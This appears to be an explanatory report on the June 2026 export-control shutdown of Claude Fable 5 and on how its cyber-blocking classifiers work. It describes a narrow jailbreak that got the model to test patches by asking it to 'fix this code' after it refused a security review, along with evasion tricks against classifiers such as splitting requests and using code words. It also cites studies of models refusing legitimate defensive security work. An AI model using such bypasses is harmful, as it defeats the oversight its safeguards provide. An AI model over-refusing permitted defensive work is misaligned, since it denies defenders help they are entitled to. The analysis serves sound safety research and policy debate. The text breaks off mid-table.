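# Can an AI model be kept from finding security bugs without harming its general coding?

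## What happened to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the terms needed

AI models that write software can also find security flaws in it. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an order that took Claude Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, off the market three days after its release. The order made it a matter of national policy whether a developer can keep a model from finding security flaws without making it a worse programmer. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify flaws by asking it to fix code, and officials wanted this workaround blocked. Security specialists replied that nobody could block it without weakening the model for people who repair software. Fable came back on 1 July with an extra filter, which also stops some ordinary programming requests.

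### Bugs, exploits and patches

A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it behave in a way its programmers did not intend. Most bugs are only a nuisance, but some are vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone can use to make software do what its owner did not allow. For example, a shop's website might have a search box that pastes whatever the customer types straight into a database command. Someone who types text in the database's command language instead of ordinary search words may bring up the shop's customer list.

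An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In the shop example, it is the line that extracts the customer list. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that a vulnerability is real, but is not a usable attack. For the shop, it might be a line that makes the search page display one hidden record.

A patch is a change to code that removes a flaw. The shop's programmer would rewrite the search so that the database treats the customer's text only as words to look for. To check the patch, and to catch any later edit that undoes it, the programmer adds a regression test, which fails on the flawed code and passes once the flaw is gone. The test would enter a hostile line in the search box and confirm that no hidden record comes back. That line might be the same one used in the proof of concept, and much of the June dispute concerns this similarity between regression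 tests and proofs of concept.

### One model, two configurations

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on 9 June. They are two configurations of one model, with identical weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model can do. Fable is the public version and has more safeguards. Mythos is for vetted users, at first the members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies that run or defend important software use Anthropic's models to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic said in its launch post that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. The company has kept the two versions since. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests.

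The main difference between the two versions is a set of safety classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that read requests and outputs and block those they classify as risky. Security work is hard to classify because so much of it is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A harmless request that a classifier blocks is called a false positive. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, the user gets a notice and an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is called fallback. At launch, Anthropic said such interruptions affected fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure also included blocks on biology and chemistry questions and on attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system.

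A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. It is universal if it unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour and narrow if it unlocks little. Before the release, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses. More than 1,000 hours of testing in it produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic warned at launch that completely ruling out universal jailbreaks was probably impossible.

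### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner. Within days of Fable's launch, Amazon's researchers found a way past the model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. The news reached the government on Thursday 11 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as almost accidental. In its account, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so the same day. In the account given by Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

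It remains unclear why Amazon ran the tests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon has said only that governments often consult it about security risks and that it does not share the details.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and explained no further. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic argued in these calls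 that the jailbreak was narrow and that other available models could do the same things.

The order was an export control, and it arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" requirement, a confidential notice telling a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), adds that the licence requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The law is unsettled on whether answering someone's prompts counts as such a release.

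Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics about the security concern.

Officials probably had concerns beyond the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. According to the same reporting, Anthropic had damaged trust by adding about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users after the government had approved it. Repairing Fable's safeguards would not have resolved the complaint about the list.

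### The return on 1 July

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. The government made its first concession on 26 June, when it approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In the announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Fable was back online worldwide on 1 July.

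In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train an improved classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report, as it describes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged in the same post that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business wrote that its AI Red Team, a group that attacks systems to test them, had worked with Anthropic on the new protections.

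Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

### What the Amazon report is said to contain

No copy of Amazon's report appears to be public. Outsiders know about it from Anthropic, from an independent reader named Katie Moussouris, and from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. Moussouris founded Luta Security and set up the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic showed Moussouris the report privately and asked for an opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that apparently no other outside expert has read it. In a passage from The Atlantic reproduced by Willison (2026), Moussouris denies being paid by Anthropic.

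By this account, the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. When they asked the models to "review the code for security issues", Fable refused. Moussouris does not specify whether a classifier or the model's own training caused the refusal. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code", and Fable complied. In several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts that test the patches, something like a set of regression tests.

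Anthropic's description has a different emphasis, and it changed over the month. On 12 June Anthropic wrote that a technique had identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and did not mention exploit code. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how the vulnerability could be exploited, which is a proof of concept or something close to one. Two weeks earlier, in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns had likewise described a jailbreak that let Fable write "proofs of concept".

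The two descriptions can be reconciled. To test a security patch, a script has to trigger the flaw in the unpatched code, and code that triggers a flaw demonstrates that the flaw is real. Moussouris explained in an interview for the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that someone could convert the test scripts into a proof of concept in several stages. According to the same interview, the finding was limited in that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code. Anthropic's account does not contradict this.

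The two accounts still differ on who did the work. Moussouris says people converted the model's output by hand, whereas in Anthropic's wording the model itself produced the demonstration. This affects how much help an unskilled attacker would have got, and nobody outside can settle it without the document. Both named sources also opposed the government's order, and Anthropic had its flagship product at stake. The people who thought the finding dangerous have published no technical account.

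Anthropic later published a list of uses that Fable's cyber classifiers should allow or block. They should allow benign uses, including fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities, and block others, including exploit development. According to published accounts, Amazon's researchers started with a request of the kind that should be allowed and, in at least one case, got a result close to exploit development.

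### What "fix" and "crippled" can mean

Officials and security experts argued in June about whether Anthropic could fix Fable, but they did not always mean the same thing by "fix". Sacks thought the problem "should be easily resolved", while Moussouris wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody can bypass, which is far harder than stopping one known technique. The July classifier stops the known technique almost completely, but it does not meet the officials' demand, and Anthropic doubts that any developer could.

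There are three kinds of measure that people might call a fix:

- Blocking requests. A classifier stops certain requests or answers, and the model behind it stays as it was. Anthropic chose this in July.
- Removing the ability. The developer alters the model itself so that it can no longer find vulnerabilities, however cleverly someone asks. The usual name for this is unlearning: further training meant to remove particular knowledge or skill from a model while keeping the rest. Experts who spoke to Axios feared that companies would respond to the order by stripping out capabilities on which defenders already rely.
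- Restricting access. The full ability stays in the model, and the developer or the government decides who may use it. Project Glasswing does this by vetting organisations. The June order did it by nationality, which in practice shut out everyone.

The warning that a fix would cripple the model is also ambiguous. It can mean that the model itself becomes worse at coding, even with no filter, or that users are blocked from using skill the model still has. Fable's safety classifiers have the second effect. When a programmer's debugging request trips a classifier, Opus 4.8 answers it, while a Mythos user with the same request can still get the stronger model's answer. Fable has the same weights as Mythos, and at launch Anthropic described its performance as effectively equal to Mythos 5's in any session without such a fallback.

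The distinction matters a good deal for what an AI developer can do about the damage, though it may not matter much to a programmer waiting for working code. Anthropic can retune a classifier without retraining the model, and a vetted user can work without the classifier. But when unlearning destroys a skill, everyone who uses those weights loses it, including the defenders in Project Glasswing. The two harms also need different tests. A coding test on the bare model would reveal lost skill but miss every request that a classifier blocks, so a test of what the public gets has to run with the safeguards on.

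## The case that it cannot be fixed and the case that it must be

David Sacks set out the government's side of the dispute on Saturday 13 June, the day after the order, and Katie Moussouris published a detailed reply to the order the following Monday. Sacks wrote about what a company must do once someone has bypassed its model's safeguards, while Moussouris wrote about whether a developer can remove this behaviour from a coding model at all. Both could be right. If a developer must either fix a bypass or withdraw the model, and cannot fix this one, then Fable should have stayed offline.

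### Moussouris's argument

Moussouris, whom Anthropic had invited to assess Amazon's report, also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Her argument, in her post for Luta Security, has three steps:

1. The prompts that worked were defensive requests. Defenders need to ask an AI to fix the bugs in a file, explain why a fix matters and write tests to check the patch.
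2. Finding, fixing and testing are one loop, and defenders run it every day.
3. A developer therefore cannot remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

Calling the requests defensive is partly a judgement, because nobody can tell from the words "fix this code" who owns the code. Programmers routinely ask for this, but an attacker who has copied someone else's program can ask for it too. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that the model has to find the vulnerabilities before it can fix them, so an attacker could use the same process to learn where they are.

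Moussouris's claim about the loop is an empirical one about how defenders work, and she is well placed to know. But even if people do the three tasks together, a model could be good at one and bad at another. If a model could repair a flaw in a file it is given but was poor at searching a large program for flaws, a developer might be able to weaken its ability to search and keep most of its ability to repair.

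The conclusion is strongest when a developer alters the model itself. A classifier leaves the model's ability unchanged and harms users only when it blocks a request they needed. Moussouris meant to include classifiers too, since she wrote that "any attempt" at a fix would weaken the model for defence. Axios reports that she said in a post on X that no fix would leave the model as useful to defenders. Taken literally, that is almost certainly true, because any filter will sometimes block a harmless request. Whether the loss is large enough to make a fix a bad idea depends on how many requests the filter blocks and how much worse the fallback answers are, and her post contains no figures on either.

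Moussouris adds that the same reasoning applies to every capable model, including foreign models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and US export controls cannot reach. She expected many of these to match Fable and Mythos within months. If they did, the order would take a tool from defenders while attackers kept an equivalent.

### Willison's and Mowshowitz's versions

Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, argues that programmers use coding models to fix bugs and that security flaws are the most important bugs to fix, so a model that couldn't repair them would fail at the most valuable part of its job. This is a good objection to a filter that stops security repairs, but a weaker one to a filter that allows the repair and stops only the code that demonstrates the flaw. Willison blames the order on officials without technical training, who had heard for months that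 models able to "craft cyber attacks" were uniquely dangerous.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, goes further than Moussouris in *The Once And Future Fable #3* and says there was no jailbreak, so nothing to fix. Mowshowitz considers an attacker who might give Fable someone else's program to repair, compare the result with the original, and look for a vulnerability where the two differ. The attacker would still have to work out what the flaw was and build the exploit. Because so much work would remain, Mowshowitz thinks Fable is no more useful to the attacker than Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which would patch the same code.

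Mowshowitz overstates some of this. He calls the tests an engineered scenario with fake code, but by Moussouris's account the researchers also used real open-source code with catalogued vulnerabilities. He also wrote that the talks in Washington were not about new restrictions, because the only possible one would make Fable unwilling to fix code. Two weeks later Anthropic announced a new classifier, trained in close collaboration with the government, and Fable still fixes code.

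### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at the security startup Corridor, organised an open letter against the order, addressed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signatories on the evening of 14 June. Ortutay's *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026) gives more than 100 a day later, and by 16 June Axios reported nearly 150. The signatories included the computer scientist Paul Vixie, Sophos' chief executive Joe Levy and security staff from companies such as Adobe and Nvidia.

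The signatories asked the government to lift the controls and commit to assessing AI risks openly and scientifically. They conceded that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons, but said the models are "not uniquely good" at it. Many signatories already used other models for security audits. They thought Fable's safeguards were, if anything, too strict. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that security workers complained online at launch that Fable would not do basic defensive tasks.

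The letter is good evidence of what defenders want from an AI model, but weaker evidence about Amazon's finding, because Moussouris appears to be the only signatory who had read the report. She writes that her colleagues had not yet read it, and presents this as a sign of how sure they were that nothing in it could justify the order. The signatories also said that the order had taken "the best models" from defenders and that other models could do what had alarmed the government. These claims are in some tension, though they can both be true, since Fable may be much better at security work in general and no better at the simple task in the report. But the more easily defenders can switch to another model, the less the order hinders them.

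### The precedents: "intrusion software" and encryption

Moussouris had fought an export control of this kind before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 countries on exports of arms and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", worded so broadly that they also covered people who report vulnerabilities, respond to break-ins or coordinate a defence. Moussouris says this threatened defenders with catastrophic delays. According to *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, she served from 2013 to 2017 on the expert group that renegotiated the text. The group eventually won exemptions for defensive work.

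The episode supports her warning that officials who try to restrict attack tools can accidentally restrict defenders too. An exemption for defenders later fixed the problem, and the controls stayed in place. The nearest equivalent for Fable would be to let vetted defenders work without the classifier, as Mythos users do. A legal exemption can depend on a person's purpose, but a classifier's only input is the conversation.

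Her other precedent is the US control on strong encryption in the 1990s. Kahn recounts that in 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back printed three lines of code for RSA, an encryption method, on a T-shirt. The reverse carried a notice that the shirt was a munition and could not leave the United States. Back encouraged people to wear it across the border. Moussouris proposed a new version with the prompt from Amazon's report in place of the code and a similar notice.

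The joke works because no border control can stop a few lines of public text. Sherman (2026) argues more generally, in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, that controls on software and data have a much poorer record than controls on physical goods. But unlike the text on Back's shirt, Fable never reaches its users, who receive only its answers, and Anthropic was able to switch it off for everyone within hours. The encryption precedent fits open-weight models much better, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

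### The administration's case

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's reasoning in a post on X, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* summarises. He described Fable as Mythos with guardrails, and said only the guardrails keep the public from using Mythos's full cyber capabilities. A partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past them. Anthropic had warned how dangerous Mythos was and, according to Sacks, had lobbied for the government to regulate it as a cyberweapon. He argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious by any definition, so Anthropic had to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that the administration acted "reluctantly" after Dario Amodei refused, and that it wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the problem.

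Much of this rests on Anthropic's own statements. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, and Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because of what it could do. If the safeguards are the only barrier, a way around them matters even when the first people to use it gain nothing of value. Anthropic has also publicly described its model as dangerous, so it can't easily argue that a bypass is no cause for concern.

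Another official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway. In his letter, as Reuters described it in Dawn, Lutnick raised the more specific fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

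Anthropic's side disputes several of these points. A source close to the company told FOX Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that officials gave no details in their first call and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The company also says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. These disagreements are about how people behaved on 12 June and have little bearing on whether the flaw was dangerous.

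That depends on how much the bypass unlocked. According to FOX Business, administration officials said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos. If that were true, the case for taking Fable offline would be very strong. But no one has published evidence for it, and the people who have described the technique in any detail contradict it. Moussouris saw requests for repairs followed by manual work. Stamos told Axios that Fable could not search the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for security bugs on request, and that Amazon did not claim it could. Anthropic wrote in its June redeployment post that the technique exposed none of the abilities specific to Mythos. It added that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found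 both extraordinarily strong. That is Anthropic's summary of the government's view, but it is hard to reconcile with a bypass that unlocked all of Mythos's cyber abilities.

The order also covered Mythos itself, and a hole in Fable's guardrails does not explain why. Mowshowitz objects that including Mythos stopped the defenders in Project Glasswing from working and protected nobody from the alleged jailbreak.

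### The demand for guardrails that nobody can bypass

In his post, Sacks asked Anthropic to repair one jailbreak. By the time the company's engineers were in Washington, officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan. Reuters reported in Dawn that the government wanted assurances that no one could use the models to harm the United States. A developer can test whether it has blocked a known technique, but not whether it has blocked every technique that someone may think of later.

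Anthropic had already replied to the broader demand in its 12 June statement, writing that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, and that someone will probably find universal ones in time. Herrera and Nolan report that many AI security experts agree and know of no technical fix.

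This judgement rests on experience, not proof. Developers have been trying to stop jailbreaks for years, and people keep finding new ones. Willison (2026), in *They screwed us*, wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the kind of attack described in the 2023 paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Willison noted that the company's more recent work on classifiers seemed relevant and still reported no universal jailbreak. Safeguards may be getting better, but they are far from guaranteed to work.

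Anthropic's alternative is defence in depth, which means layering several imperfect protections. The company tries to ensure that any jailbreak is either narrow or very hard to find, and it monitors how people use the model so that it can stop attacks quickly. To support this monitoring, it keeps the data of Fable's customers for 30 days, which it says has somewhat hurt its relations with them. It also warned that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, developers could hardly release new models. An administration official gave Axios a partial answer, saying that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos, but this holds only until a competitor catches up.

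Anthropic and Moussouris each say that a different problem cannot be fixed. Anthropic says that any filter will let some harmful requests through. Moussouris says that a filter will stop defenders from doing useful work, even if no attacker could beat it. Together, these problems leave a developer with an awkward choice, because making a filter stricter to catch more attackers usually blocks more defenders as well.

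On 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic still called full robustness "probably impossible".

### Did the safeguards fail?

Moussouris denies that the researchers bypassed anything. In the Atlantic interview that Willison quotes, she called the result "the model working as intended". Sacks treated it as a plain failure of the guardrails.

Fable refused to review the code for security issues and then agreed to fix it, which is a difficulty for Moussouris. Either the refusal was correct and the researchers found a way around it, or the repair was correct and Fable was too cautious in refusing the review. Anthropic later called the behaviour a "borderline case", because it deliberately blocks some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous and the technique gave access to one of them. So Sacks was right that the researchers got Fable to do something the safeguards were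 supposed to stop, and Moussouris was right that it was ordinary defensive work.

There is a better argument for the government than the one Sacks made. Amazon's researchers found only simple flaws, but that may not matter if someone could use their technique to find serious ones. Mowshowitz compares Fable to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. People would want to know how it got out even though it hurt nobody.

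Mowshowitz rejects the comparison in this case and proposes an experiment to settle it. Testers would take real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would then try to exploit it through Fable, using Amazon's technique, while others tried with the two weaker models. If Fable did no better than those models, the technique would have given attackers nothing new.

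Anthropic used a check that was easier to pass, which was whether weaker models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. They could, so the researchers had obtained nothing special, but this does not show what the same technique would have produced on a harder target.

### Removing the ability or blocking its misuse

Sacks asked for a repair to the guardrails. Moussouris's central claim is that the model's security capability "cannot be removed" without harm, but Sacks had not asked Anthropic to make the underlying model worse at security.

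Moussouris's argument can be restated so that it does apply to guardrails. If attackers and defenders send the same request, a filter that reads only the request has to stop both or neither. But a classifier can also examine what the model produces, and it might allow a patch while stopping a script that triggers the flaw. It might also allow work on one file but stop a search through an entire operating system. Each of these restrictions would hinder defenders in some way, and the first would block the regression tests that Moussouris says they need.

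The July classifier stops the reported technique almost every time, so a fix in Sacks's sense was possible. But it also interferes with harmless work more often, as Moussouris had warned. The remaining disagreement is over how much more often, which can be measured.

### Who should bear the cost of uncertainty

On 12 June the government had a worrying report but no settled view of how much the technique could do. The administration wanted Anthropic to bear the burden of that uncertainty by keeping the model offline until the problem was solved. If officials were right about the danger, each day of delay gave foreign intelligence services a chance to use the technique. The letter's signatories thought the burden would fall on defenders instead. Stamos told Axios that defenders were racing to fix bugs before attackers used them, and that shutting down the best tools in the middle of that race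 was "absolutely foolish".

Experiments cannot settle who should carry a risk while the facts are unknown, but there was more agreement on this than the tone of the dispute suggests. Mowshowitz thought the government's reasons were nonsense, yet he believed Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked and then argued its case, partly because a future request might be justified. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts, but it complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting advanced models may sometimes be right, provided the rules are clear and consistent. Their main complaint was how little evidence the government offered before acting.

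Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By the published accounts, Amazon's technique would score low on the first three, since weaker models could do the same, the flaws were simple, and people had to do part of the work by hand. It would score very high on the last, because anyone might type "fix this code".

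Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed how serious they are. This promise would not have settled the argument of 12 June, when the government wanted the model offline before anyone had confirmed anything.

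## How a blocking classifier works and why it stops ordinary coding requests

Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor but still blocked the technique. Sacks thought the problem was easy to resolve, while Moussouris thought nobody could remove the behaviour without harm. Anthropic acted on a view between these two, that a developer can block the behaviour with some harm to ordinary coding and can adjust the amount of harm. How far the developer can adjust it depends on how the filter works.

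### From request to fallback

A classifier runs alongside the model and leaves its weights unchanged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a cyber filter with two stages. The first is a probe, a small formula that screens all traffic. It scores the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. If the score is high enough, the exchange goes to the second stage, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful cyber work. The results of both stages together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

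Anthropic based this on its filter for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The probe in that filter computes σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. The system averages the score over recent text so that one alarming word does not trigger it. In a month of trials on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but goes unnoticed by the user.

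The weapons filter checks the request, then checks the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. Anthropic's previous version used separate classifiers for requests and answers, and some attackers got past both. Some scattered the pieces of a forbidden question among the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model answer in code words that seemed harmless without the question. Attackers hired to test the older version found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. In the new version they found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate, though these are small numbers.

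The classifier has to read code because attackers can hide requests in it. According to Anthropic's current help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Someone might ask for help with a slow web page and have Fable's answer blocked because the project folder contains an old exploit that the team keeps for testing.

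The fallback to Opus is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but not in software that reaches Fable through the company's programming interface. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers, explains that developers have to set up the fallback themselves. Without it, their program receives a reply marked as a refusal, and a coding tool that isn't built to handle one may stop.

Opus has cyber safeguards too, but they are narrower. If they also object to the request, the user gets no answer at all.

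### Choosing a threshold

The filter gives each request a score, and Anthropic has to choose the score at which the filter blocks. Some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Any threshold in the range where their scores overlap lets some harmful requests through and stops some harmless ones.

A classifier that is accurate by most standards can still block mostly harmless requests, because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. Statisticians call this the base rate problem. Suppose Fable receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests and 19,998 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 200 would be harmful.

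Suppose also that both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and on 4.38 for harmful ones. A threshold of about 2.05 then gives the figures above. The table shows the effect of moving the threshold by comparing this one with a looser and a stricter one, again using invented numbers.

| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped, of 100 | Harmless requests stopped, of 999,900 | How many times worse a miss must be than a false block to justify this threshold |
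|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 92 | 1,350 | about 290 |
| 2.05 | 99 | 19,998 | about 18,000 |
| 1.5 | 99.8 | 66,800 | about 205,000 |

Going from 3.0 to 2.05 blocks seven more harmful requests and over 18,000 more harmless ones. Going from 2.05 to 1.5 blocks, on average, less than one more harmful request and nearly 47,000 more harmless ones.

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. The odds that a request with a given score is harmful equal the odds before scoring, here 1 to 9,999, multiplied by the ratio of the two curves' heights at that score. At a score of 2.05, the ratio is about 0.55, which gives odds of roughly 1 to 18,000. Blocking such a request makes sense only if letting a harmful one through is at least 18,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That weighting may be reasonable if the harmful request leads to an attack on a hospital, but it is much less reasonable if the attacker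 would have got the same answer from another model.

A developer can set a classifier's threshold by first deciding how many false blocks it will tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through.

A developer can also improve the classifier, which moves the two curves further apart. Between the older weapons filter and the final one in that paper, the share of real traffic refused fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses fell by almost three quarters. A better classifier can therefore reduce false blocks without weakening protection. But improving a classifier takes research and retraining, whereas a company can move a threshold quickly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable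 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work to narrow a related classifier. Staff rewrote its constitution (the written rules about what to block and allow), consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained and tested the classifier.

### Why harmless and harmful requests look alike

Better training can separate the curves only as far as the text of the requests differs. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), most of them at the AI security company Irregular, give an example in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. A user asks a model to scan a private Python codebase for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of common security flaws in web applications. As with "fix this code", both the request and a good answer are the same whether the user owns the code or has stolen it.

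An attacker can copy any statement of purpose that a legitimate user might add to a request. When Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions, the models refused one and complied with the other because the openings differed. The researchers argue that a user's true intent generally cannot be inferred reliably from the request, so a filter should judge the technical work requested and ignore the stated purpose.

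They illustrate this by extending the Python request step by step:

- Scanning for syntax errors and unused imports contributes nothing to an attack.
- Scanning for the OWASP flaws contributes a little.
- Scanning for them and writing an exploit for each contributes a lot.
- Doing all this, then finding vulnerable targets online and running the exploits against them, is nearly a complete attack.

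A classifier can tell these requests apart from the text alone, so it doesn't have to guess at motives. Plain security scans are difficult because they are common in defensive work and are also the first step of a break-in. Attackers can also split a large job into requests that each look like one of the milder steps. Linder and colleagues accept that their method does not catch this alone and needs controls that work across many requests. The classifier could be stricter with each small step, but that would stop more defenders.

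*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often this resemblance affects defenders. The study used 2,390 legitimate prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. They refused 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. They also refused 43.8% of prompts about system hardening, which means tightening a system's settings against attack.

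When students said they were authorised or on the defending team, the models refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% otherwise. Students may have mentioned this mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of the difference. But when the researchers reworded those prompts to leave out the authorisation, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statement itself apparently caused some of the refusals. Jailbreakers often pretend to be authorised, and the researchers suspect that models have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign.

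These figures do not transfer directly to Fable. Campbell and colleagues tested three models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and counted refusals by the models themselves, whereas Fable's classifiers are separate systems. They also detected refusals by matching patterns in the text, which can misclassify some answers. But a classifier cannot check a claim of authorisation either. Anthropic now checks identity and purpose outside the conversation, through the application process described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

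### The four categories of July 2026

When Fable returned in July, Anthropic published the rules its cyber classifiers were meant to follow. The rules divide requests into four categories, and the company has since changed some of the rules. The table shows how Anthropic intended to treat each category in July, with examples from programming.

| Category | Intended treatment on Fable 5 | Examples |
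|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Block | Writing or debugging ransomware; writing code that evades antivirus software |
| High-risk dual use | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts | Developing an exploit; escaping from a virtual machine; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests but block a large fraction | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research |
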